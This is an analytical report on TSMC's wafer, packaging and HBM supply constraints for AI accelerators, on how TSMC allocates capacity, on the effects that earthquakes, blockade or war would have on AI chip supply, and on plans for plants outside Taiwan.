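Supply-chain sources cited by TechNode put TSMC's N3 capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. Analysts' estimates used by Epoch AI put its CoWoS capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. According to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), TSMC plans to increase CoWoS capacity more than 60% by 2027.

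| Measure | Figure | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N3 capacity, second quarter of 2026 | 160,000–175,000 wafers a month | Estimated |
| N2 capacity, end of 2026 | About 90,000 wafers a month | Estimated |
| N2 capacity, 2027 | More than double that of 2026 | TSMC's forecast |
| CoWoS capacity, end of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month | Estimated |
| Capital spending, 2026 | $60–64 billion | Disclosed plan |
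| High-performance computing, third quarter of 2026 | 68% of revenue | Disclosed |
| N3 and N2, third quarter of 2026 | 33% and 8% of wafer revenue | Disclosed |

TSMC's accounts make the estimate of 160,000 to 175,000 N3 wafers a month plausible. In the second quarter, N3 brought in at most $12.1 billion, or 30% of the company's $40.2 billion revenue. At the estimated rate, TSMC would have made 480,000 to 525,000 N3 wafers in the quarter, so each would have sold for at most $23,000 to $25,100. That is a little above the roughly $20,000 that SemiAnalysis reported in 2021, and TSMC has raised its prices since.

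N2 is growing much faster than the older nodes. If wafers made up the same share of TSMC's revenue in the second and third quarters, N2 sales roughly tripled between them, N3 sales rose by 28% and N5 sales hardly changed.

### How the shortage spread from packaging to wafers

An accelerator needs logic dies, HBM and packaging, so the scarcest of these limits how many chips a designer can ship. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM were the limits in 2025. It estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply that year, but only about 12% of the wafers made on 3nm to 5nm processes.

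Few companies other than accelerator designers buy CoWoS or HBM, so these four would use most of the supply even in a year of plenty. The fact that they used nearly all of it therefore doesn't prove that it was scarce. TrendForce provides better evidence of a packaging shortage, reporting that CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023. It stayed short although capacity grew about fivefold in two years, from an estimated 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023.

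The 12% figure is more informative, because phone and PC companies also want advanced wafers. AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding other customers, which they couldn't do for packaging.

In 2026 N3 wafers became scarce too. TrendForce attributes the shortage to accelerators moving from 4nm to 3nm between late 2025 and 2026, before most high-end phone and PC processors had moved to 2nm. Designers settle most chip designs one to three years before production, so few could switch when N3 capacity was full.

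Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares aren't comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, which measures something different.

| | Epoch AI | Chiam and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | Chips shipped in 2025 | 2026 and 2027, as forecasts |
| Wafers in the total | All 3nm to 5nm wafers worldwide, about 3.2–3.5 million | TSMC's N3 wafers only |
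| What counts as AI | Accelerators from four designers | Accelerators, the CPUs that control them and networking chips |
| AI's share | About 12% | Just under 60%, then 86% |

Much of the difference comes from the narrower total. AI's share of N3 alone would have been small in 2025, because most accelerators had not yet moved to it.

AI's use of wafers has also grown a lot. Epoch AI's 12% share for 2025 is about 400,000 wafers. If TSMC ran at its mid-2026 capacity for all of 2026, it would make about 2 million N3 wafers, and AI's 60% share would be 1.2 million. That would be more than a third of Epoch AI's 2025 total, even without the Blackwell GPUs still made on the 5nm family. Some of the increase comes from counting CPUs and networking chips, which Epoch AI doesn't include.

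Packaging remains tight. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that CoWoS constraints were easing, but in July chief executive C.C. Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. Wei's account deserves more weight than Chiam's because it is more recent and his company runs the packaging lines. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that N3, N2 and CoWoS were all in short supply by September.

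The March analysis helps explain why packaging could become short again so quickly. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the number of N3 wafers it expects to make, because extra packaging lines would have no dies to work on. If TSMC makes more wafers than planned, it will have little spare capacity to package them.

Bigger packages also take up more CoWoS capacity. If every package grew from 3.5 reticles to 5, a 60% rise in CoWoS wafers would produce only about 12% more packages, although each one would hold more silicon. Wei said he welcomed Intel's competing EMIB packaging because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

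### Why HBM can't easily catch up

The memory makers can make HBM or ordinary memory (DRAM) for PCs, phones and servers. A bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4. HBM's much higher margins used to make up for this, but the shortage has raised prices so much that margins on ordinary DRAM now match or exceed those on existing HBM contracts. Accelerator companies may have to pay more in the next contracts, for 2027, to persuade the memory makers to expand HBM production.

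Weak phone and PC sales could free some memory capacity. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free ordinary DRAM equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. Because HBM needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit, the freed capacity could meet only about 20% to 27% of that demand. Chiam and colleagues expected shipments to fall by only 10% to 15%, and thought the memory makers had already planned for that.

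### Why TSMC can't add capacity quickly

TSMC was slow to expand. The AI building boom began in late 2022, but Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. A fab takes 18 to 24 months to build, so one begun in 2025 could add little supply in 2026.

At first, TSMC was short of cleanrooms, the halls with filtered air that hold chipmaking machines. In March, Chiam and colleagues said TSMC had no room for more N3 machines and wouldn't be able to meet demand for the next two years. TSMC now has nearly 20 plants under construction worldwide. It plans to start N3 production at a new fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, in the first half of 2027, and at another there in the first half of 2028. New N3 production should also start in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 and in Japan in 2028.

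Dies take about 16 weeks to get from the fab into a shipped accelerator, so even the first of these fabs will add few accelerators before late 2027. The additional N3 fabs are an exception for TSMC, which doesn't usually expand a node once it has reached its planned size.

In the meantime, TSMC is getting more wafers from its existing fabs. It is converting N5 machines to make N3 wafers and sharing capacity among N7, N5 and N3. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 lines to run above 100% of their official capacity in the second half of 2026, partly because TSMC was moving some processing steps to other fabs. These measures work quickly, but they can't add as much capacity as a new fab, and converting N5 machines leaves fewer N5 wafers for chips such as Blackwell.

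New cleanrooms also need machines, and these have become harder to get. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that Wei said in June that TSMC was short of equipment for advanced chips and that the toolmakers blamed parts shortages. In July, finance chief Wendell Huang said TSMC saw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. By October, he described equipment supply as tight.

On 4 December, Wei told customers at a ceremony in Arizona, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you." TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026) reports that he then picked out executives from ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the audience and told customers to complain to them. Applied Materials makes machines that deposit films, and Lam Research makes deposition and etching machines.

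Huang's July statement and Wei's complaints can both be true, since a plan can be on schedule and still fall short of what customers want. Wei has a reason to blame the toolmakers, because TSMC's own low spending in 2023 and 2024 helped cause the shortage. But ASML agrees with him about the next two years.

ASML expected to make at least 80 EUV machines in 2027 and had nearly sold out of them by September, according to KSL's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*. It planned to make about 110 in 2028. In October, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the planned supply for both years "will not fully meet the demand of our customers", according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML could add perhaps a dozen machines for 2028, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*.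 The first phase of its new factory space in Eindhoven won't open until 2029.

SemiAnalysis estimated in 2021 that making 15,000 N3 wafers a month takes ten EUV machines. At that rate, 110 machines could support 165,000 wafers a month, about as many as TSMC's N3 lines can make now, and another dozen could support 18,000 more. TSMC won't get all the new machines, because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are also buying them to make memory. Each machine may support more wafers than SemiAnalysis estimated, though, since N3E needs fewer EUV passes than the first version of N3 and newer machines work faster. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs, which add capacity sooner than a new machine can.

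Higher spending raises output only slowly. TSMC is putting 70% to 80% of its 2026 budget, or roughly $42 billion to $51 billion, into advanced processes. If a fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion, as assumed earlier, that would pay for capacity of about 84,000 to 102,000 wafers a month, most of it arriving in 2027 or later. Wei gave rising equipment prices as one reason for the larger budget, so some of the extra money won't add capacity. Analysts expect TSMC to spend more in 2027, with forecasts that average $75 billion and go as high as $90 billion.

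### How TSMC decides who gets wafers

TSMC has chosen not to rely on price to ration wafers. Wei said in July that customers couldn't survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold price increase and that he didn't want to squeeze them out of the market. TSMC still raises prices, and TechNode reported that it was planning an increase of up to 15% for N3 in the second half of 2026.

An increase of that size would hardly deter an AI company. Even at a low estimate of six Rubin GPUs per wafer, doubling a $20,000 wafer price would add about $3,300 to the cost of each GPU, less than a tenth of the $35,000 price assumed earlier for a merchant chip. The price needed to balance supply and demand would therefore be far higher, and phone companies would have to pay it too. A price that high would also give every customer a stronger reason to help a competing foundry.

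TSMC charges less than many buyers would pay, so it has to choose between them in other ways. It starts from customers' forecasts but makes its own estimate of demand, because the forecasts are too optimistic when added together. Wei said he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC also sends teams to check the progress of American data centres and their power supply, so that its chips don't end up in storage. These checks probably favour customers whose data centres are nearly ready, although TSMC hasn't said that it allocates wafers on that basis.

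Early commitments also matter. According to TrendForce, Nvidia was among the first to see that supply was tightening and reserved large amounts of 4nm and 3nm wafer capacity and CoWoS in advance. It did the same for HBM, circuit boards and the special glass cloth used in the boards. A large, profitable company can do this more easily than a newcomer, because buyers have to commit money long before they sell the chips.

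Chip companies don't disclose the terms of their deals with TSMC, so the role of prepayment is unclear. One step up the supply chain, ASML now demands down payments that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, called "enough to hurt" if customers cancel. ASML is also holding off on taking orders for 2029 and 2030, partly to avoid selling out before some customers have had a chance to order.

Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" and say it gives AI customers priority over consumer electronics. Accelerators have large dies and complex packages, so each one brings in more revenue. AI companies also make long-term computing commitments, which let TSMC forecast demand several years ahead. The phone market is mature and has less room to grow.

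Apple, TSMC's biggest phone customer, is still protected by its size. Chen's supply-chain sources say that Nvidia and Apple continue to dominate TSMC's advanced wafers and packaging, but that Annapurna, Amazon's chip design unit, has won more N3 capacity as Amazon has taped out more AI chips. A company with several designs ready for production can evidently get more capacity even when TSMC is full.

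### Who lost out

Google is one of TSMC's biggest AI customers, but in April TrendForce reported that Google had been slower than Nvidia to secure critical components and that the resulting shortages were holding back its growth. A shortage of parts such as circuit boards can therefore delay Google's TPUs even when it has enough wafers.

Broadcom, which helps design TPUs and Jalapeño, faces similar limits. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) lists wafers, advanced packaging, optical components and circuit boards as constraints but gives no amounts. This fits Tan's statement in September that Broadcom could ship significantly more than it had forecast. Google and OpenAI both depend on Broadcom, so a shortage there can affect several custom chips at once.

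Phone companies may lose the most N3 capacity. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to displace almost all phone processors and CPUs from N3 in 2027, partly because phone companies already planned to move to N2. Companies that can't get enough N3 wafers may have to sell older processors for longer or move to N2 sooner than planned.

TSMC's phone business hasn't shrunk so far. Its smartphone revenue fell by 4% in the second quarter and rose by 10% in the third, compared with 22% for high-performance computing. Higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean TSMC made more phone chips, because N2 wafers cost more and phone companies have been moving to them.

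### Turning phone wafers into accelerators

Chiam and colleagues calculated how many more accelerators TSMC could make if phone companies gave up some of their N3 wafers. They expected smartphones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Moving 25% of those (about 109,000) to AI would be enough for about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s (Ironwoods). That is roughly 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer. Moving 5% (about 22,000) would be enough for about 0.1 million more Rubins or 0.3 million more TPUs.

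Six Rubins per wafer seems low. Each Rubin needs two compute dies of about 8 square centimetres each. A wafer would yield about 26 Rubins if it held 64 of these dies and 82% were usable, as in the earlier example of an experienced foundry. Rubin systems also need N3 wafers for their CPUs and network switches, and early yields may be lower than 82%. These could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it, so the estimate is safer as a minimum than as a forecast.

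More wafers alone wouldn't be enough. At 288 GB each, 0.7 million Rubins would need about 200 million GB of HBM, nearly 5% of Chiam and colleagues' estimate of the year's HBM demand. TSMC would also need the CoWoS capacity to package them. If phone wafers became available but HBM did not, most of the extra dies would have to wait for memory.

### What a custom design changes

While TSMC's fabs are full, a new accelerator design doesn't increase the number of wafers they make. If OpenAI gets N3 wafers for Jalapeño, another customer, such as Nvidia, Google or a phone company, gets fewer. OpenAI might have more chips, but the world's supply would be about the same.

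The 80,000 or so Jalapeños in OpenAI's next 100 MW would need about 1,500 wafers, less than 1% of a month's N3 capacity. This assumes about 52 good compute dies per wafer, on the same 82% assumption. At the 13 or so compute dies per wafer implied by SemiAnalysis's Rubin figure, they would need about 6,300 wafers. The full 10 GW agreement with Broadcom, or about 8 million chips, would need between 150,000 and 630,000 wafers, roughly one to four months of TSMC's entire N3 capacity. OpenAI would spread these orders over several years, but they would still be large enough for other customers to notice.

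A company that orders a custom chip can ask TSMC for wafers, either itself or through its design partner, instead of waiting for a share of Nvidia's chips. This helps most when Nvidia can't or won't fill the company's whole order, and it may justify a custom design even if the chip is no cheaper than a GPU.

Chip design also affects how much work each wafer does. Jalapeño's single compute die can read memory at 15.4 TB a second, while Rubin has 22 TB a second for two compute dies, or 11 TB for each. Jalapeño therefore gets about 40% more memory speed from each large N3 die, which helps when writing answers because memory speed is usually the limit there. But it also uses 216 GB of HBM per compute die, compared with 144 GB for Rubin, so it saves wafers by using more memory. Whether that increases the total supply of computing depends on whether wafers or memory are scarcer at the time.

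Over several years, custom chips might lead TSMC to make more wafers. TSMC bases its decisions about new capacity on its estimate of total demand, so a large, credible order from OpenAI or Meta could persuade it to start another fab. The effect would be small if these orders replaced ones that Nvidia would otherwise have placed for the same data centres.

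## What would an interruption at TSMC do to AI?

If TSMC stopped making chips, every accelerator designer that competes for its wafers would run short at about the same time. The damage would depend on how long the halt lasted and on whether TSMC lost only production time or also its unfinished wafers and machines.

### What chip companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the United States have to describe their main risks in an annual filing called a Form 10-K. Lawyers write these passages to protect the company, so they cover almost everything that could go wrong and rarely estimate how likely each problem is. The passages are more useful for their specific facts about suppliers.

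TSMC makes all the wafers for AMD's processors and GPUs at 7nm and below, while GlobalFoundries, an American company, makes most of those on older nodes. AMD buys many manufacturing services order by order, so those suppliers don't have to make more than it has already ordered. Other companies do nearly all of its assembly and final testing in China, Malaysia and Taiwan. AMD warns that a change in relations between China and Taiwan could disrupt its suppliers there.

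Broadcom reported in the *Form 10-K* it filed in December 2025 that TSMC had made about 95% of the wafers Broadcom bought from outside manufacturers that year. Google's TPUs and OpenAI's Jalapeño also depend on TSMC. Broadcom designs most of its products for one process, typically at one fab or foundry, and generally has no long-term capacity commitments. It warns that TSMC could cut deliveries to it at short notice.

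Nvidia lists TSMC and Samsung as foundries in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) but doesn't disclose how much each produces. It has paid deposits and premiums and signed long-term agreements to secure capacity. These should leave it better protected than AMD or Broadcom when TSMC is choosing between customers, but they wouldn't get it chips if the fabs stopped. Nvidia also warns that qualifying a new foundry would add costs and delays. Some of its lead times have already exceeded 12 months.

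TSMC itself lists more possible causes of an interruption, including earthquakes, typhoons, drought, cyberattacks, sabotage and geopolitical tension. Most of its fabs, and many of its suppliers, are in areas prone to natural disasters. It also buys some raw materials from a single supplier, so a problem at that supplier could stop its production lines.

### What past shocks did

Earthquakes are the best-documented interruptions. The losses in the table are after insurance and come from TSMC's annual report.

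| Earthquake | Magnitude | TSMC's loss | Share of that quarter's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | 7.2 | About NT$3 billion ($93 million) | 0.4% |
| January 2025 | 6.4 | About NT$5.3 billion ($161 million) | 0.6% |

The April 2024 earthquake was Taiwan's strongest in 25 years. TSMC said that more than 70% of its tools were running again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. It scrapped some wafers, but none of its EUV machines were damaged, and it expected to make up most of the lost output in the same quarter.

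The January 2025 earthquake was weaker, but it struck closer to the big fabs in Tainan and cost more. Press reports put the number of scrapped wafers in the tens of thousands, while TSMC gave no total. The $161 million loss makes those reports plausible, since it would cover the cost of making about 24,000 N3 wafers at the earlier estimate of about $6,800 each. The true number could be higher or lower, because the loss also includes damaged equipment and excludes any insurance payments.

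Another large earthquake, of magnitude 7.0, struck off northeastern Taiwan in December 2025. Shaking in parts of TSMC's Hsinchu site reached the evacuation threshold, according to Benzinga's *Earthquake Hits Taiwan Semiconductor Facilities, Revenue Risks Surface* (2025). TSMC's losses were minor. Chen and Chen, in *TSMC's secret behind countering quake risks*, credit this to measures the company adopted after a destructive earthquake in 1999. TSMC now anchors its tools, builds seismic isolation into new fabs and rehearses salvaging equipment.

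A bad batch of chemicals did more damage than any of these earthquakes. In early 2019, faulty photoresist from a supplier spoiled wafers at one TSMC fab, which TSMC expected to cut its revenue for the quarter by about $550 million, or more than 7%. Engineers can fix shaken machines within days, but they can't repair a wafer after a faulty chemical has ruined one of its layers.

These cases are good evidence that TSMC recovers quickly from local accidents, but much weaker evidence about a halt lasting months. TSMC also had spare capacity to catch up in 2019 and 2024, but it has none on N3 now. If it lost three days of N3 output to an earthquake today, customers would probably never get those chips.

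### Power, gas and the war on Iran

TSMC reports that power cuts and voltage dips have sometimes interrupted its operations. Its electricity tariff also rose by 25% in April 2024 and another 14% that October, about 43% in all. TSMC's margins allow it to afford higher prices, but it can't make chips without a steady supply of power.

Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and generates almost half its electricity from natural gas. The gas arrives by ship as a very cold liquid, which is hard to store for long. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2025) describes 26 war games of a Chinese blockade, run for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute. It estimates that Taiwan's gas would run out in about ten days and its coal in about seven weeks.

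The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, put some of this supply at risk. Qatar has provided around 30% of Taiwan's liquefied gas in recent years, and its tankers leave the Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz, along Iran's coast. Qatar is also one of the largest producers of helium, which fabs use to cool wafers. But TSMC's revenue rose by about 16% between the second and third quarters of 2026, so the war didn't cause a long halt. Taiwan may still have paid more for gas or drawn down its stocks, which TSMC's revenue wouldn't show.

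### Blockade, war, sabotage and trade measures

Two widely cited estimates of what a conflict over Taiwan would cost the world make quite different assumptions.

| Estimate | Event | Loss | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade | Well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk | Lost trade and products that need Taiwanese chips, but not sanctions or knock-on effects |
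| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade | About 5% of world output in the first year | Chips, shipping, sanctions, tariffs and financial markets |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Invasion that draws in the United States | About 10% of world output, or $10 trillion | The same |

Rhodium's figure comes from *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, by Vest, Kratz and Goujon, which attributes up to $1.6 trillion a year of it to companies being unable to get the chips they need. Both estimates probably understate the loss from a chip shortage today, because TSMC's quarterly revenue has more than doubled since the more recent one.

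The figures describe the loss if the event happens and don't account for its probability. Forecasts of the probability vary widely, partly because forecasters define the event differently. Customs inspections of ships bound for Taiwan are much more likely than an invasion but much less likely to close a fab. Small differences in yearly risk also grow over time. A 2% chance each year becomes about 10% over five years, and 5% becomes about 23%.

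Even a low probability of an interruption would justify spending a lot on prevention. If the probability were 2% a year, a $10 trillion loss would have an expected cost of $200 billion a year, more than three times TSMC's planned capital spending for 2026. Each chip buyer would bear only a small part of that loss, so none has a reason to spend nearly that much.

Sabotage would probably do less damage than a war, unless it reached many fabs at once. A fire or explosion usually affects one site. A cyberattack could spread further, and TSMC acknowledges that one might shut down production lines. Malicious software has got into the company's systems before.

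Governments can also interrupt supply without stopping a fab. In April 2025, the United States began to require licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed. AMD took a charge of about $800 million and later reversed about $360 million of it after receiving some licences. TSMC kept running, and the rule affected only one group of buyers. A measure that blocked TSMC's imports of machines or materials would affect all buyers, though probably more slowly.

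### How quickly deliveries would stop

An accelerator spends months in production, so a halt at TSMC wouldn't stop deliveries immediately. Using Epoch AI's lags of 16 weeks for dies and 8 weeks for packaging, the outcome depends on which stage stops:

- If only the wafer fabs stop, packaging can continue with finished dies, and accelerators keep shipping for about 16 weeks.
- If packaging stops too, only accelerators that have already been through it can ship, which takes about 8 weeks.
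- If nothing can leave Taiwan, deliveries from the island stop at once, even if the fabs are still running.

Chips stocked elsewhere would delay the effects somewhat. Epoch AI assumes that Google and Amazon put their own chips straight into use, while Nvidia and AMD hold inventory. But Nvidia keeps finished goods in Asia, so a blockade could trap some of them.

The effect of a halt depends as much on what happens to the unfinished wafers as on how long the halt lasts. Based on the earlier estimates of monthly output and a production time of 17 weeks per wafer, TSMC has roughly 630,000 to 680,000 N3 wafers in progress at any time. If a long power failure ruined them all, TSMC would have to start again with blank wafers, and even a four-week halt would stop deliveries for about 21 weeks.

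The next table shows how this would affect the number of installed chips. A company starts with a stock of 100 and expects steady deliveries to bring it to 200 after a year. If deliveries stop for six months, the stock is 150 at the end of the year. The other rows apply the lags to halts that start on the first day.

| Event | Weeks of deliveries in the year | Stock after a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
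| No interruption | 52 | 200 |
| Fabs stop for 26 weeks, unfinished wafers survive | 26 | 150 |
| Fabs stop for 4 weeks, unfinished wafers lost | 31 | 160 |
| Fabs stop for 26 weeks, unfinished wafers lost | 16 | 131 |
| Fabs and packaging stop all year | 8 | 115 |
| Nothing leaves Taiwan all year | 0 | 100 |

Deliveries are growing, so a halt late in the year would remove more chips than an equally long halt at the start. If the stock grew from 100 to 200 over the year at a constant percentage rate, losing the first six months of deliveries would leave 159 at the end of the year, and losing the last six would leave 141.

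If a war destroyed TSMC's fabs, recovery would take years. TSMC would have to rebuild them, and by the earlier estimates, replacing the roughly 110 EUV machines on its N3 lines could take more than a year of ASML's entire output.

### What would happen to AI in the meantime

Existing models would keep working, because the chips that run them don't need a constant supply of new parts from TSMC. Some chips would fail and not be replaced. If 5% failed each year, a company that started with 100 chips and received no new ones would have 95 after one year.

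Developers could even keep training new models. By the earlier estimate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 6,430 current chips for 90 days, and the largest developers already have far more chips than that. Developers could also keep improving their algorithms, but progress that depends on much larger training runs would slow down.

The shortage would probably reduce training before it affected users. Suppose the company in the table uses 60 of its 100 chips to serve customers and 40 for research and training. If demand from customers doubled during the year, serving them would take 120 chips. Without an interruption, the company would have 200 chips, leaving 80 for research and training. With a stock of 150, only 30 would be left, and with 131, only 11. The company could raise prices or limit usage to keep more chips for research, but then some customers would get less than they wanted.

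A halt at TSMC would affect companies differently. Google, which held about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could keep using what it had. A company still waiting for its first large deliveries of a chip, as OpenAI is for Jalapeño, would be much worse off. Owners of older chips could charge more for them, so cloud companies with large fleets might earn more per chip while their growth stalled.

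### Why several chip vendors share one risk

Anthropic (2026) says its mix of Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs provides "greater resilience" for customers. The mix does help if one vendor's chip has a design fault, a cloud provider has an outage, or another customer outbids Anthropic for one kind of chip. But TSMC makes the compute dies for all three kinds of chip, so an interruption there would affect them all.

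Suppose three vendors all rely on TSMC, and each has a 5% chance of failing to deliver in a given year for reasons that don't affect the others. The chance that all three fail together is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If TSMC also has a 2% chance of a long halt, which would cut off all three vendors at once, the chance of losing all three rises to about 1 in 50. Adding a fourth vendor that uses TSMC would barely change that figure.

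The vendors' chips span two process families, 5nm and 3nm, so a customer with several kinds of chip may escape the effects of an accident like the 2019 photoresist failure, which affected one fab. But an earthquake near Tainan or a blockade could interrupt several nodes at once. The vendors also share their HBM suppliers, which are mostly in South Korea, and Nvidia lists both South Korea and Taiwan among the places where tensions could harm its business.

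Nvidia's Samsung-made Groq 3 chips are only a small exception to AI's dependence on TSMC. If deliveries of Rubin GPUs stopped, the Groq chips could run some models from their own memory, but they couldn't replace the GPUs in training.

### Does dependence on TSMC deter a war?

Some people argue that the world's dependence on TSMC makes a war less likely. On this view, China and the United States both need Taiwan's chips, so China has a reason not to attack and the United States has a reason to defend the island. The journalist Craig Addison called this the "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name. Bloomberg Economics' estimates give the argument some support. In its war scenario, China's economy shrinks by about 17% in the first year and the American economy by about 7%.

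The main weakness of this argument is that China now gets much less of TSMC's most advanced output. Huawei can no longer order from TSMC, and Nvidia says in its *2026 Annual Report* that it is effectively shut out of China's market for data-centre chips. A halt at TSMC would therefore directly harm American AI companies more than Chinese ones, whose domestic chips come from SMIC. A Chinese government that saw AI as a contest with the United States might count that as a benefit.

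The benefit to China would be small for a long time, though. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for all of 2026 equals about two weeks of Nvidia's. Even if TSMC shipped nothing for a year, American companies would keep the chips they had already installed, and Huawei would need many years at its current rate to match them. China would also face the sanctions and lost trade that make up much of Bloomberg's estimate, whether or not it gained ground in AI.

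China would gain little from capturing the fabs, because they need spare parts, chemicals and engineers from countries that would probably stop cooperating. Destroying them would be much easier. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed that Taiwan and the United States deter an invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's facilities themselves. The proposal relies on the idea of a silicon shield, but it also shows how the fabs' importance could make them targets.

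The shield is a stronger deterrent to a full invasion, where China would face enormous costs that are hard to avoid, than to gradual pressure. China could inspect or delay gas tankers without declaring a blockade, and stop if the reaction was too strong. Taiwan has about ten days of gas in storage, so it might have to ration electricity before other governments agreed on a response, and TSMC is one of the largest users on the grid.

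## Can chip buyers reduce their dependence on TSMC?

A buyer worried about an interruption at TSMC can have TSMC make its chips outside Taiwan, or it can give some orders to another foundry. A TSMC fab in Arizona would keep running through an earthquake in Tainan or a blockade of the island. The Arizona fab wouldn't help if a new TSMC process failed or if TSMC gave scarce wafers to another customer, because the buyer would still depend on one company. Another foundry would help in those cases too, if it could make the chip.

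| Problem | TSMC fab abroad | Another foundry outside Taiwan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earthquake, blockade or power failure in Taiwan | Helps if packaging is also outside Taiwan | Helps on the same condition |
| New TSMC process fails | Doesn't help | Helps |
| TSMC raises prices or favours other customers | Hardly helps | Helps |
| Cyberattack spreads through TSMC's systems | May not help | Helps |
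| Shortage of HBM | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

### TSMC's plants outside Taiwan

TSMC's largest foreign site is in Phoenix, Arizona. TSMC says its planned investment there has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. At the groundbreaking for the fifth fab, on 4 December 2026, President Trump put the figure at $365 billion, but GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that TSMC hasn't raised the total since July.

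| Plant | Process | Volume production | Main use or current state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arizona, first fab | N4 | Since late 2024 | Running |
| Arizona, second fab | N3 | Third quarter of 2027 | Machines going in |
| Arizona, third fab | N2 and A16 | By the end of the decade | Machines due from September 2027 |
| Arizona, fourth fab | N2 and A16 | No date | Early construction |
| Arizona, fifth fab | Not specified; A14 is planned for Arizona | No date | Begun in December 2026 |
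| Japan, first fab | Mature nodes | Since late 2024 | Image sensors |
| Japan, second fab | N3 | 2028 | On schedule |
| Germany | Mature nodes | Planned for late 2027 | Cars and industry |

The A16 and A14 processes follow N2. The German plant is TSMC's only project in Europe. It will cost €10 billion and won't make AI chips, according to *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips* (Stan, 2026).

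TSMC's schedule in Arizona has slipped before. In December 2022 the company planned to start N3 production there in 2026. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* says the first fab took nearly five years from groundbreaking to production, compared with about two in Taiwan. That seems too long, since construction began in 2021 and volume production in late 2024, but even three and a half years is much longer than in Taiwan. The second fab is now slightly ahead of its latest schedule, and the first accelerators to use its dies should ship around the end of 2027.

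TSMC says only that the Arizona campus will make tens of thousands of wafers a month. Assuming the second fab reaches 25,000, it would add about 15% to TSMC's mid-2026 N3 capacity. At SemiAnalysis's low figure of six Rubins per wafer, that would be enough for 150,000 Rubins a month, but Nvidia would have to share the wafers with other customers. In April 2025, before adding another $100 billion to the plan, TSMC said that about 30% of its capacity for N2 and later processes would eventually be in Arizona.

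TSMC's wafer prices depend on where it makes them, chief executive C.C. Wei said in October (三立新聞網, *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*). AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan. Even a 20% premium would add only about 2% to the price of a Rubin, so the number of wafers available in Arizona matters far more than their cost.

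Packaging is a bigger obstacle. TSMC started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in the spring of 2026, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026), and it hasn't said which chips the plant will package. Until it opens, most accelerator dies made in Arizona have to go to Taiwan for CoWoS. During a blockade of Taiwan, TSMC could therefore make plenty of dies in Arizona but deliver almost no finished accelerators. Amkor, a specialist firm that already does some CoWoS work, is building its own packaging plant in Arizona and plans to start production there in 2028.

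### Sites in Texas

TSMC is also considering Texas. *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) describes the company's filing for local tax breaks on a campus in Brazos County. About $14 billion would go on tools and equipment, most of it in 2030. *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings* (Mencinger, 2026) reports that expansion in Arizona beyond TSMC's current plans is a low priority.

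Sherman, a city north of Dallas, is another possible site. *TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman* (Wang, 2026) cites state development documents about a $45 billion investment in two fabs, but the documents don't name the manufacturer. An application for tax breaks doesn't commit TSMC to build. Even if it does build in Brazos County, no accelerator buyer would get chips from there this decade.

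### Taiwan's rules on exporting processes

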